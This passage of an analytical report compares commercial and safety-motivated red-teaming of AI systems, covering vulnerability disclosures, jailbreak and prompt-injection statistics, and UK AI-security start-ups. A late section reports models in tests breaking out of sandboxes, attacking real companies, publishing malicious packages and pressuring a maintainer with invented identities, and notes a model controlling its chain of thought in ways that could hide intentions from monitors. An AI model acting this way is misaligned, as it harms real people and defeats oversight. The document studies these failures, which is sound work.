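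Cursor has handled other reports much faster. It worked with Novee on the flaw that an agent could trigger and finished the fix in February 2026, while Mindgard was waiting for an answer. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a different flaw, which let a repository run commands before the user agreed to trust it. Cursor fixed it in three days and then closed the report as informative, the label HackerOne had first given Mindgard's report. A company can evidently use that label for a flaw it considers worth fixing, so researchers and customers cannot infer much from it.

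Other makers besides Cursor have this problem. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight related flaws in seven coding agents. All eight let a repository's Git settings run commands, and four were still unpatched when the article appeared.

### What kind of flaw, and who found it

The findings fall into three groups, according to where the fault lay:

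| Finding | Where the fault lay | Did the attacker have to manipulate a model? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed, language servers | Ordinary software | No | Fixed December 2025 |
| Cursor | Ordinary software | No | Fixed by August 2026 |
| Zed, MCP tools | Connection between model and tools | No | Fixed December 2025 |
| Antigravity | Connection between model and tools | Yes | No fix recorded by December 2025 |
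| Claude and Snapchat's chatbot | The model itself | Yes | Snap closed the report; Anthropic gave no relevant reply |

Only the last two rows involve the kind of weakness most people associate with AI security. The MCP flaw in Zed is a borderline case. It existed because Zed had added an AI assistant, but an attacker could have exploited it without the assistant processing any text.

Mindgard's accounts are vague about how much its product contributed to finding these flaws. The company attributes the Zed findings to "the Mindgard solution", while Swanson thanks Aaron Portnoy and the team at Mindgard. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025) credits "our team leveraging Mindgard technology". The post on Cursor attributes the discovery to Mindgard without linking it to the product. The chatbot findings came from a researcher who describes conducting the conversations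 personally. Yet in its August 2026 press release, Mindgard wrote that its platform "has been used to uncover" more than 150 vulnerabilities, and included the Cursor and Antigravity flaws among its examples.

This wording leaves open how much of the work the platform did and how much people did. The product may well have helped with Antigravity. Mindgard regards obtaining a target's system prompt as a key step in finding flaws, and its reconnaissance software tries to do this. Antigravity's prompt showed which instructions the model would treat as binding. But Mindgard also used the program's code to work out the order in which Antigravity ranks its instructions, which sounds more like a specialist's work. Prompts alone would not have exposed the Cursor flaw, which lay in how the editor searches for files.

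Mindgard could show whether its platform finds these flaws without a specialist's help by running it that way on the old versions of Zed and Cursor and publishing the results. Without such a test, the disclosures are good evidence that Mindgard employs skilled researchers, but weaker evidence that a customer's own staff would find similar flaws with the product.

### Eighty, 150 or 175 vulnerabilities

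The number of vulnerabilities Mindgard reports finding has grown quickly. In March 2026 the company announced that its platform had identified more than 80 "publicly reported vulnerabilities" in the previous 90 days. Its August press release put the figure at more than 150 and called the vulnerabilities publicly disclosed and high-impact. In November its home page, *Attack-Led Security for AI Systems & Agents*, gave both "175+" and "more than 150" for what appears to be the same count.

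A more informative count was available that month in Mindgard's *Disclosures*, which covers 38 products from 24 makers:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the maker | 156 | 100% |
| Accepted by the maker as valid | 132 | 85% |
| Fix confirmed | 98 | 63% |

Mindgard's own list has 156 vulnerabilities, including some still going through coordinated disclosure. At least 15 were labelled "Upcoming", so at most 141 had published details. Mindgard cannot have publicly disclosed 175 vulnerabilities if it had reported only 156, and even 150 looks too high. These figures could be right only if Mindgard counts findings that it leaves out of its list, or treats a title published without details as a public disclosure.

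If more than 80 of the 156 reports came from that 90-day period, all the other months since mid-2025 produced at most 75 between them. The total by November would be far larger if the March figure were Mindgard's normal pace.

The number of records is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses Mindgard found, because one examination of a product can produce several. The 15 upcoming records involve only four makers, and Zed closed both of its flaws with a single change. Most of the 15 are ordinary software faults, such as memory errors and missing checks on who is sending a request, in programs that engineers use to run or store models. These faults can be serious for a bank that runs its own models, for instance, but they are different from the chatbot and agent failures that the phrase "AI vulnerabilities" suggests. Mindgard's totals count both kinds together.

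Mindgard does not publish how many of its findings have CVE numbers. The Cursor flaw and at least one of the Zed flaws have them. AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, lists the Antigravity finding with the number Google gave the report. A public identifier helps customers find out whether a flaw affects them, but it does not mean the maker agrees with the finding. VulnCheck, for example, issued the Cursor number without waiting for Cursor to request one.

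The 98 confirmed fixes are the most useful number because each one means that a maker took a report seriously enough to change its product. That makes them harder to inflate than a count of reports. However, Mindgard compiled the tally itself and does not break it down by severity. Mindgard also benefits from publicity. It announced its funding round four weeks after the Cursor disclosure and used that flaw as its first example.

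### Two replies about chatbots

In spring 2026 Mindgard reported that it had obtained prohibited violent content from Anthropic's Claude and from Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. In a post on 6 May, it compared how Anthropic and Snap had responded.

Snap, which makes Snapchat, answered in less than a day. Its security team concluded that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability affecting Snapchat's users or infrastructure. The team pointed to a notice warning users that the chatbot may sometimes give harmful replies, and closed the report as informative. Mindgard disagreed, reasonably objecting that a disclaimer does little to reduce the danger, but credited Snap with reading the report and explaining its decision.

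Mindgard wrote to Anthropic on 17 April at the address that the company's disclosure policy gives for AI safety reports. Anthropic replied the same day with an apparently automated message that treated the report as a complaint about a ban on Mindgard's account and linked to an appeals form. Mindgard wrote back to correct the mistake, and says it sent five follow-up messages over two weeks, none of which had been answered when it published.

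This account comes only from Mindgard. Judging by the quoted reply, a system seems to have sent the email to the wrong queue. If so, perhaps nobody at Anthropic assessed the findings. Cursor's head of security gave a similar explanation for that company's first silence. For a researcher, this has much the same effect as a refusal, except that there is no stated reason to dispute.

Mindgard dates the first discovery to 7 February, almost ten weeks before it wrote to Anthropic, although it extended the work after a news investigation in March. Snap had only a week between Mindgard's first message and publication. The tests of Claude used Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the results may not apply to the versions people use now.

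A later complaint about Anthropic suggests that it still handled such reports unevenly. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes a researcher who worked with colleagues at CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher reported two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Months later, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the researcher tried one of them again and found that the same prompts still worked. Anthropic did not answer further messages. This account is also one-sided, but it shows that Anthropic had processed at least one outside jailbreak report, which it apparently never did with Mindgard's.

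### Why security teams turn away harmful output

Snap's answer follows from the usual job of a security team, which is to protect a company's systems and users from attackers. A jailbreak leaks no other customer's data, and the people it endangers may never have used the product. Qi and colleagues would still call this a security failure, because the model was supposed to refuse. But a team that counts only harm to the company's users and systems can close the report within its own rules.

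Makers also have practical reasons to treat jailbreaks differently from software flaws. Cursor's flaw had a definite cause, and the planted program stopped running once engineers changed where Cursor looks for Git. A jailbreak works some of the time, and often the maker can only reduce how frequently it succeeds. Two jailbreaks with quite different wording may exploit the same weakness, so duplicate reports are hard to spot. Software can also generate jailbreaks by the thousand, so a fixed payment for each one would be ruinous. Security engineers may also be unable to judge whether a reply is dangerous, and Microsoft's team had to consult specialists.

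These are good reasons not to pay a bounty on every jailbreak, but much weaker reasons to give researchers nowhere to report one. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Researchers would therefore often have to guess whether a company wanted reports of jailbreaks.

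Mindgard wants makers to decide separately whether a report earns a reward and whether the product needs fixing, which Cursor treated as one decision. The customer on Cursor's forum asked for a permanent public page listing each fix and the version that contains it. Swanson argues that products should be safe as installed, without users having to find the right setting. Each of these changes would have helped Cursor's customers. They would do less for someone reporting harmful output, because there is often no single version in which a jailbreak stops working and no setting that a user could have changed.

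Reports of that kind need a separate channel, staffed by people who can assess them and pass them to the model's trainers. They also need a more exact answer than "resolved". If a repair makes a jailbreak work less often but doesn't stop it, a maker that retests it only a few times may see no success and close the report too soon. It would be more honest for the maker to tell the researcher how many times it tried the attack after the repair and how often the attack still worked.

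It is also harder to decide when to publish a jailbreak than a software flaw. Once Zed had released its new version, Mindgard could describe the flaws in detail at little risk to anyone who had updated. A jailbreak may never get such a fix, and the same approach may work on other companies' models. A researcher can warn the public by publishing the result and the maker's reply while withholding the wording that produced it. Mindgard partly did this in May, when it censored parts of the output and withheld the exact text of one prompt. Outsiders then cannot check the finding, and have to rely on the researcher's word or on a maker that may not answer.

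## 2022 to 2026: how safety-motivated red-teaming compares

When Mindgard obtained violent content from Claude, it wrote to a public email address, and its findings may never have reached anyone who could judge them. Other testers receive a model before its release, sometimes with protections removed, and talk regularly to the engineers who built it. They mainly want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and increasingly whether it might attack someone without being told to.

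OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The British government set up its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025. Much of its work is still about safety in the sense that Qi and colleagues use.

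### What the testers get, and what they look for

AISI had tested more than 30 of the most capable models by December 2025, when it published its first public account of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI tests what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards that should prevent this.

In one capability test, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who could use a leading model as for those who had only the internet. Odds are not the same as chances, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. The uncertainty is wide, from 2.8 to 7.9 times, but even the lowest figure is a substantial difference.

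AISI researchers tested some of the protocols written by models in a real laboratory and found them feasible. This makes it hard to dismiss jailbreaks on the grounds that a model's dangerous advice is too naive to use, as sceptics still could in 2024.

Thorough tests of safeguards need the developer's help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company provided when UK AISI began attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. AISI's team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking models received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

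The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. AISI attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI made repairs, and AISI attacked again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its filters. Anthropic, which has a similar arrangement, values government testers for their knowledge of intelligence analysis and national security.

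Test results can also change how a company releases a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of this rating, OpenAI encrypted the stored model, restricted its use inside the company and added a system that watches for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools, before releasing it in September 2026.

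AISI contributed to the same document, but had less time than it wanted. It found that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, in 93% of samples. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could do so in 48%. A model with this ability could hide its intentions from a monitor that reads the text. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

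### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The best-known measurement in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. AISI's experts tried to get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

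AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The time needed to find one is a more useful measure here than the success rate, which would be 100% for both systems and hide the improvement. That time still depends on the attackers' skill and knowledge of the target. Seven hours is one working day for a specialist, which a determined group could easily spare. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. A real attacker would also have to avoid detection. Towards the end of the work with OpenAI, AISI's testers set off many warnings while developing their attacks, and OpenAI would probably have closed their accounts if bans had been switched on.

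The improvement was also uneven. Xander Davies of AISI gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, according to the summary of Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can remove these models' trained refusals with little effort and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

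AISI found that more capable models were not reliably safer, and the American testing body CAISI found the same in its hijacking competition. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work each company put into its defences.

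Hours of expert effort may soon be a poor measure, because software can do more of the searching. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers have also automated work on their defences. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an agent that writes attacks, and reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its internal test, up from 96.23% for the previous model. The remaining 0.21% could still matter if an attacker has similar software.

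### Two thousand people against 22 models

AISI also sponsored a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for US$171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and AISI, describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. In each, the agent had a policy to follow, and the attacker tried to make it leak private data, adopt a harmful objective, produce prohibited content or take a forbidden action. Competitors did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each attempt, and AISI's experts could review a verdict if a competitor appealed.

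The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The researchers report an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because they divided the successes by the number of user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. The competitors got every model to break its policy repeatedly, on every kind of behaviour tested.

The route of the attack made a large difference:

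| What the attacker wanted | Attacker typed to the agent | Attacker planted text in material the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The researchers use "prompt injection" loosely to cover both routes. The fraudster in the bank example would be using the more successful route, shown on the right of the table. The scenarios differed between the two routes, so the table does not isolate the effect of the route, but the route on the right was more successful in every category with figures for both.

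The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the policies, depending on the model, and about ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. Because the attacks had all worked before, these figures measure how well a good attack carries over to other models, not how often an average one succeeds. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones.

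Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds on indirect prompt injection between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks saved from two of the earlier rounds. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like progress since the spring of 2025, although the scenarios were different. The attacks were also several months old, and people who could adapt to Astra's replies might have succeeded more often.

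### Six points of comparison

| | Commercial security red-teaming | Safety-motivated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One organisation's product, including its instructions, tools and data | A model and its developer's safeguards, often before release |
| Assumed attacker | A fraudster, thief, competitor or dishonest insider | Someone who wants to cause severe harm, or the model itself |
| Harm counted | Losses to the buyer and its customers | Severe harm to anyone |
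| Effort before stopping | As much as the buyer has paid for | Often until an attack works, or until time runs out before release |
| Who sees the result | The buyer, who may keep it private | The developer and often a government; the public sees a part |
| Who must act | The buyer's engineers, and sometimes its supplier | The developer, which alone can change the model |

How much a clean result shows depends on the effort behind the test. If a bank pays for a week of testing and the testers find nothing serious, the bank has learned that those testers couldn't find a serious flaw in a week. AISI's experts keep testing until they find a universal jailbreak, if they can, and then report how long it took. A commercial buyer could ask for the same measurement, and would learn more from it than from a low attack success rate.

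The last two rows of the table compare incentives. The bank pays for the test, suffers if it ignores the findings and can make many of the repairs itself. In safety-motivated testing, the people at risk are outsiders who never see the report, and the developer bears the cost of any repair or delay. AISI works with companies by voluntary agreement, so it can press a developer to act but depends on that developer for access.

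Public reporting gives a developer another reason to act, but AISI uses it sparingly. AISI acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report does not name the two systems in the comparison of ten minutes and seven hours, so a customer choosing between models cannot tell which developer had the weaker safeguards.

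### One research assistant, tested twice

Suppose a pharmaceutical company gives its chemists a research assistant built on a rented model. The assistant searches published papers and the company's lab records, suggests experiments and orders materials from approved suppliers.

A commercial tester would start by identifying what the company could lose. A competitor might plant an instruction in a paper so that when a chemist asks the company's AI assistant for a summary, it sends unpublished results to an outsider. A contractor with access to one project might persuade the assistant to reveal another. The tester would test both routes many times, try to trigger an order that nobody had approved, and look for ordinary flaws in the software around the model. The company could fix most of what the tester found by restricting which records the assistant can open for each user and having a person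 approve orders. If the assistant also explained something dangerous about a virus, the tester might report a breach of policy but probably could not judge whether the explanation was correct.

A safety tester would start with the underlying model, probably before the pharmaceutical company had rented it, and would have little interest in the company's secrets. Biologists would compare people working with and without the model to see whether it could help someone with little training complete a step they would otherwise fail. If it did, other specialists would attack the safeguards and record how long the attacks took. Their report would go to the developer, and the pharmaceutical company might never hear of it.

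A model can pass either test and fail the other. It can refuse to help a dishonest employee make a toxin but still send the company's unpublished results to a competitor, or the reverse.

Both tests could also miss the same risk. The company's chemists have good reasons to ask about toxins and viruses, so the developer might agree to loosen the safeguards for them. AISI warns that more permissive access can bring weaknesses that are difficult to fix. A stranger who stole a chemist's password could then use a more dangerous model than the public can. The commercial tester might treat the stolen password only as a threat to the company's data, while the safety tester might have examined only the public version. The company and the developer would have to arrange their own test of what a stranger could do with the stolen password and the loosened safeguards.

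### The case for one craft, and the case for two

Commercial and safety-motivated red-teaming can be seen as one craft because they share techniques and some of the same organisations do both. Both use jailbreaks, prompt injection and models that write attacks, and both depend on judges that make mistakes. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, runs its competitions with a government institute, and Microsoft's team tests the company's products for both security flaws and harmful advice. AISI has also worked with the NCSC on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, the same problem Mindgard faced with its chatbot findings.

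Some failures also fall under both kinds of work. In July 2025, CAISI found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team of only software specialists or only language model specialists might well have missed the combined attack.

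The first argument for treating commercial and safety-motivated red-teaming as separate crafts is about who will pay. An organisation pays for red-teaming to protect itself. It has no commercial reason to spend another month testing whether its supplier's model could help a stranger make a weapon, and it lacks the access and the biologists to do so. Even if the two kinds of red-teaming share techniques, the weapons test won't happen unless someone commissions it. A government could change that by funding the work or requiring it.

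Another argument for treating security and safety-motivated red-teaming as separate crafts, and one that is harder to answer with more funding, is that an outside attack tests only whether someone can make a model misbehave. It does not show what the model will do when nobody is attacking it, including whether it will pursue aims of its own.

### The model as target and as actor

In July 2026, three organisations found that models under test had attacked real systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200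 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the three incidents it found. In each, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

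The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
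- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

These models were told to attack something and went beyond the limits of that instruction, though nobody had jailbroken them or planted instructions for them. This differs from a test in which the model is the target and fails if an attacker makes it break its rules. To find failures that occur without an attacker, a tester has to give a model a task, tools and an opportunity to overstep, and then study what it did. The research assistant could fail in a similar way, with no competitor involved, by using a password it found in a colleague's notes to open a database it needed.

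Anthropic first judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's own tendencies. It partly withdrew this judgement in a longer assessment in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. It had also rerun Mythos 5 from various points in its incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that should have stopped them, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

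The revision strengthens the case for testing models as actors, but Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. The model took its assigned goal too far, which can do a lot of damage even without a hidden purpose.

AISI also had an incident, which it discovered on 28 July and describes in its *Incident Report*. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found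 no evidence of real harm.

The nine runs do not give a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

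How models act in tests also depends heavily on the scenario. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced extremely hard hacking problems with an easier prize hidden in equipment they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the equipment 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI was right to warn that this would not prove Astra respects every boundary. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models had.

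A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and recommended more study of whether the model could tell it was being evaluated. Developers have no evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a new model, but METR's reviewers said they were more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

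Commercial buyers have their own reasons to want such tests. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work, giving them confusing instructions but not instructing them to misbehave. Without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and Astra in 6.8%. An unauthorised payment costs a bank the same whether a fraudster or an overeager AI agent sends it. The attacks in Mindgard's public list begin with something a hostile user sends, so a bank that relied only on them would not learn how its agent behaves in ordinary use.

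### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry examples and research papers and found little agreement on what AI red-teaming means, what role it can play in regulation or how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They accept that companies can use it effectively in private, but they think presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

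Public definitions partly support them. A 2023 US executive order, which OpenAI quotes in its paper on external red-teaming, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A company could meet this broad definition with either seven hours of attacks by experts or an afternoon of asking a model offensive questions.

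Developers and government testers can answer by pointing to fixes. OpenAI changed its safeguards because of AISI's reports, and AISI believes that they became substantially stronger. But these accounts come from the organisations that did the work, and they describe the kind of private testing that Feffer and colleagues already accept. They do not help outsiders tell a demanding test from a token one. To do that, outsiders would need the company to publish who attacked the system, for how long, with what access, and what it changed afterwards. A statement that experts have red-teamed a product includes none of this information, but OpenAI published much of it about its work with AISI.

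Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk, for AI, to a search for flaws in individual models. They want teams from several disciplines to examine the whole system, including its users and surroundings, from its design onwards.

The July incidents bear them out. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither was watching the tests closely enough to notice. Anthropic had audited Mythos 5 before release without finding signs of misalignment this serious. More jailbreak attempts would not have exposed any of these problems. AISI made a related mistake when it kept giving agents open internet access after they had become capable enough to misuse it.

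Some testers had already moved toward what Majumdar and colleagues recommend. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent as a complete product, and by July 2026 AISI was red-teaming the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. After the incidents, AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its exercises, and Anthropic set security requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, with access to confidential records and staff. METR can therefore look into why people missed the problem, which testers cannot learn by attacking a model.

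## 2020 to 2026: other British academic ventures that test AI systems

The British government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (DSIT, March 2025) estimates that 66 companies sell security for AI systems in the country. Only 14 of them, including Mindgard, specialise in it, and these have a median of 16 staff in Britain. The other 52 sell it alongside other services. They include security companies such as Darktrace and CrowdStrike, and larger groups such as Deloitte and IBM.

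The consultancy Perspective Economics made the count for DSIT. It started with 2,537 companies from government datasets, business databases and web searches, and narrowed them to 303. Of these, 268 had readable websites, and a language model and human reviewers used the text to classify what each company sold. This identified 108 companies that protect AI systems, 147 that mainly use AI to improve ordinary security products, and 13 of little relevance. Of the 108, 66 were active and registered in Britain.

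DSIT calls the result indicative. The classifications rely on company websites, which describe what a company wants to sell and may overstate or understate what it can do. People checked only about 50 of the classifications against the original sources. The companies classed as specialists also differ widely. Harmonic Security protects data that might leak into AI tools, and SECQAI works on quantum algorithms. DSIT estimates that the 14 specialists have £68.6m in revenue and 277 staff, or about £248,000 per employee, compared with about £196,000 across the British cybersecurity industry. That seems high for a group of mostly small, young companies.

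London has 59% of the 66 firms' registered offices, but 34 of the firms have their headquarters abroad. A registered office is also weak evidence of where a firm's work began. Mindgard, for example, has a London address, but its work began elsewhere.

DSIT does not separate university ventures from the rest. It names Holistic AI among the specialists and lists Starling Bank and Unilever as customers, for example, but does not say where the company came from or whether those customers bought red-teaming. The origins of the ventures in this table are clearer:

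| Venture | University link | What it does | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybPass | Sheffield spin-out | Attacks AI systems and checks their compliance, now mainly for vehicles and drones | Seeking paid pilots, February 2026 |
| AdvMLTester, probably later MLighter | Middlesex research project | Attacks machine-learning models | No recorded use |
| Trent AI | Cambridge professor among its founders | Searches agents' code, tools and permissions for flaws | Raised US$13m, April 2026 |
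| Trismik | Cambridge spin-out | Measures language models | New product, April 2026 |
| CyberThemis | Teesside research project | Monitors and documents legal compliance | Start-up programme, 2024–25 |

None of these ventures mainly sells attacks on a customer's chatbot, as Mindgard does. CybPass came closest, and has since moved toward other customers.

### CybPass: from banks to driverless vehicles

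CybPass began as AI security research at the University of Sheffield. It went through the CyberASAP programme a year after Mindgard did. Its chief executive, Ping-Chen Lin, founded it at 23 and calls it the university's first cybersecurity spin-out.

The original product was automated penetration testing for AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *CybPass* describes a service mainly for financial companies, covering models that detect fraud or trade shares. The team argued that testing an AI system manually took at least 15 days, cost at least US$7,000 and might expose the customer's model or training data to the tester. It based its tests on MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's list of risks for language models, so it probably intended to attack language models too. At that stage it had a proof of concept and wanted investors and early users.

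By autumn 2025 CybPass was selling to different industries. Deeptech Labs' *Cybpass* lists it under transport, aerospace and defence, and describes three AI agents that handle threat analysis, penetration testing and compliance. Lin's reasoning, in an interview for IT Security Guru's *Next Gen Spotlights* (2026), was that a self-driving vehicle runs several AI models that its maker keeps updating, but safety rules assume software that stays the same. The maker may therefore have to repeat slow manual checks after each update. Car makers are a sensible market for automated testing because they have to produce evidence for a regulator, whereas a bank can often decide for itself how much testing its chatbot needs.

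Lin said in February 2026 that CybPass had customers in Europe, Asia and the United States, but also that its goal for the next 12 months was to sign paid pilots and turn them into longer contracts. Some of those customers may therefore have been trying the product without paying. These descriptions include no flaws that the software found and no comparison with a human tester, whereas Mindgard publishes a list of flaws.

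### Middlesex: a tool without a company

Mahdi Aiash and Hector Menendez of Middlesex University London worked on AdvMLTester, a project to find exploitable weaknesses in machine-learning systems. The university announced that they had won CyberASAP funding to turn it into a product. A Middlesex tool called MLighter then appeared in CyberASAP's fifth year, the one just before Mindgard's. AdvMLTester and MLighter are probably the same project, since they share a university, a funder and a purpose.

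Innovate UK KTN's *MLighter* describes MLighter as a web-based tool for programmers and software testers, who often lack ways to test a model as they would test ordinary code. The user supplies a model, its data or its code. According to OECD's *MLighter*, an algorithm then alters inputs in a specified way and learns which alterations make the model miss what it should detect. For a bank's fraud detector, the altered inputs might be fraudulent payments disguised just enough to pass as normal. This attack targets a model that sorts things into classes, like the image classifiers in Lancaster's PINCH study. Neither description of MLighter mentions language models.

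The OECD's entry lists no use cases, and neither description mentions a company. Most CyberASAP projects do not produce one. Computer Weekly's *Innovate UK cyber startup programme gets £10m funding booster* counts 42 new companies from 200 projects. Other projects in the programme have also worked on AI security. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Cyber ASAP Demo day booklet 2024* (2024) includes ECG.ai, from the University of Strathclyde, which aimed to make AI models more secure and resilient. CyberThemis, from Teesside University, followed a year later. Innovate UK Business Connect's *CyberThemis* describes continuous monitoring for organisations that build language-model applications and must comply with the European Union's AI Act. A company could use it to show compliance, but would still need someone to attack the application.

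### Trent AI: looking at the agent's surroundings

Trent AI does not appear to be a university spin-out, although its chief scientist, Neil Lawrence, is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026) reports that Lawrence, Eno Thereska and Zhenwen Dai, all former Amazon Web Services engineers, founded the company in 2025. The article mentions no university licence or shareholding.

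Its product uses four groups of AI agents. One searches the customer's own AI agents for flaws, including in their code, the outside tools they use and the systems they run on. Another ranks the flaws by severity, a third suggests fixes that a developer can apply with a few clicks, and the fourth tracks how the application's security changes over time. The software also simulates how an attacker might combine several flaws.

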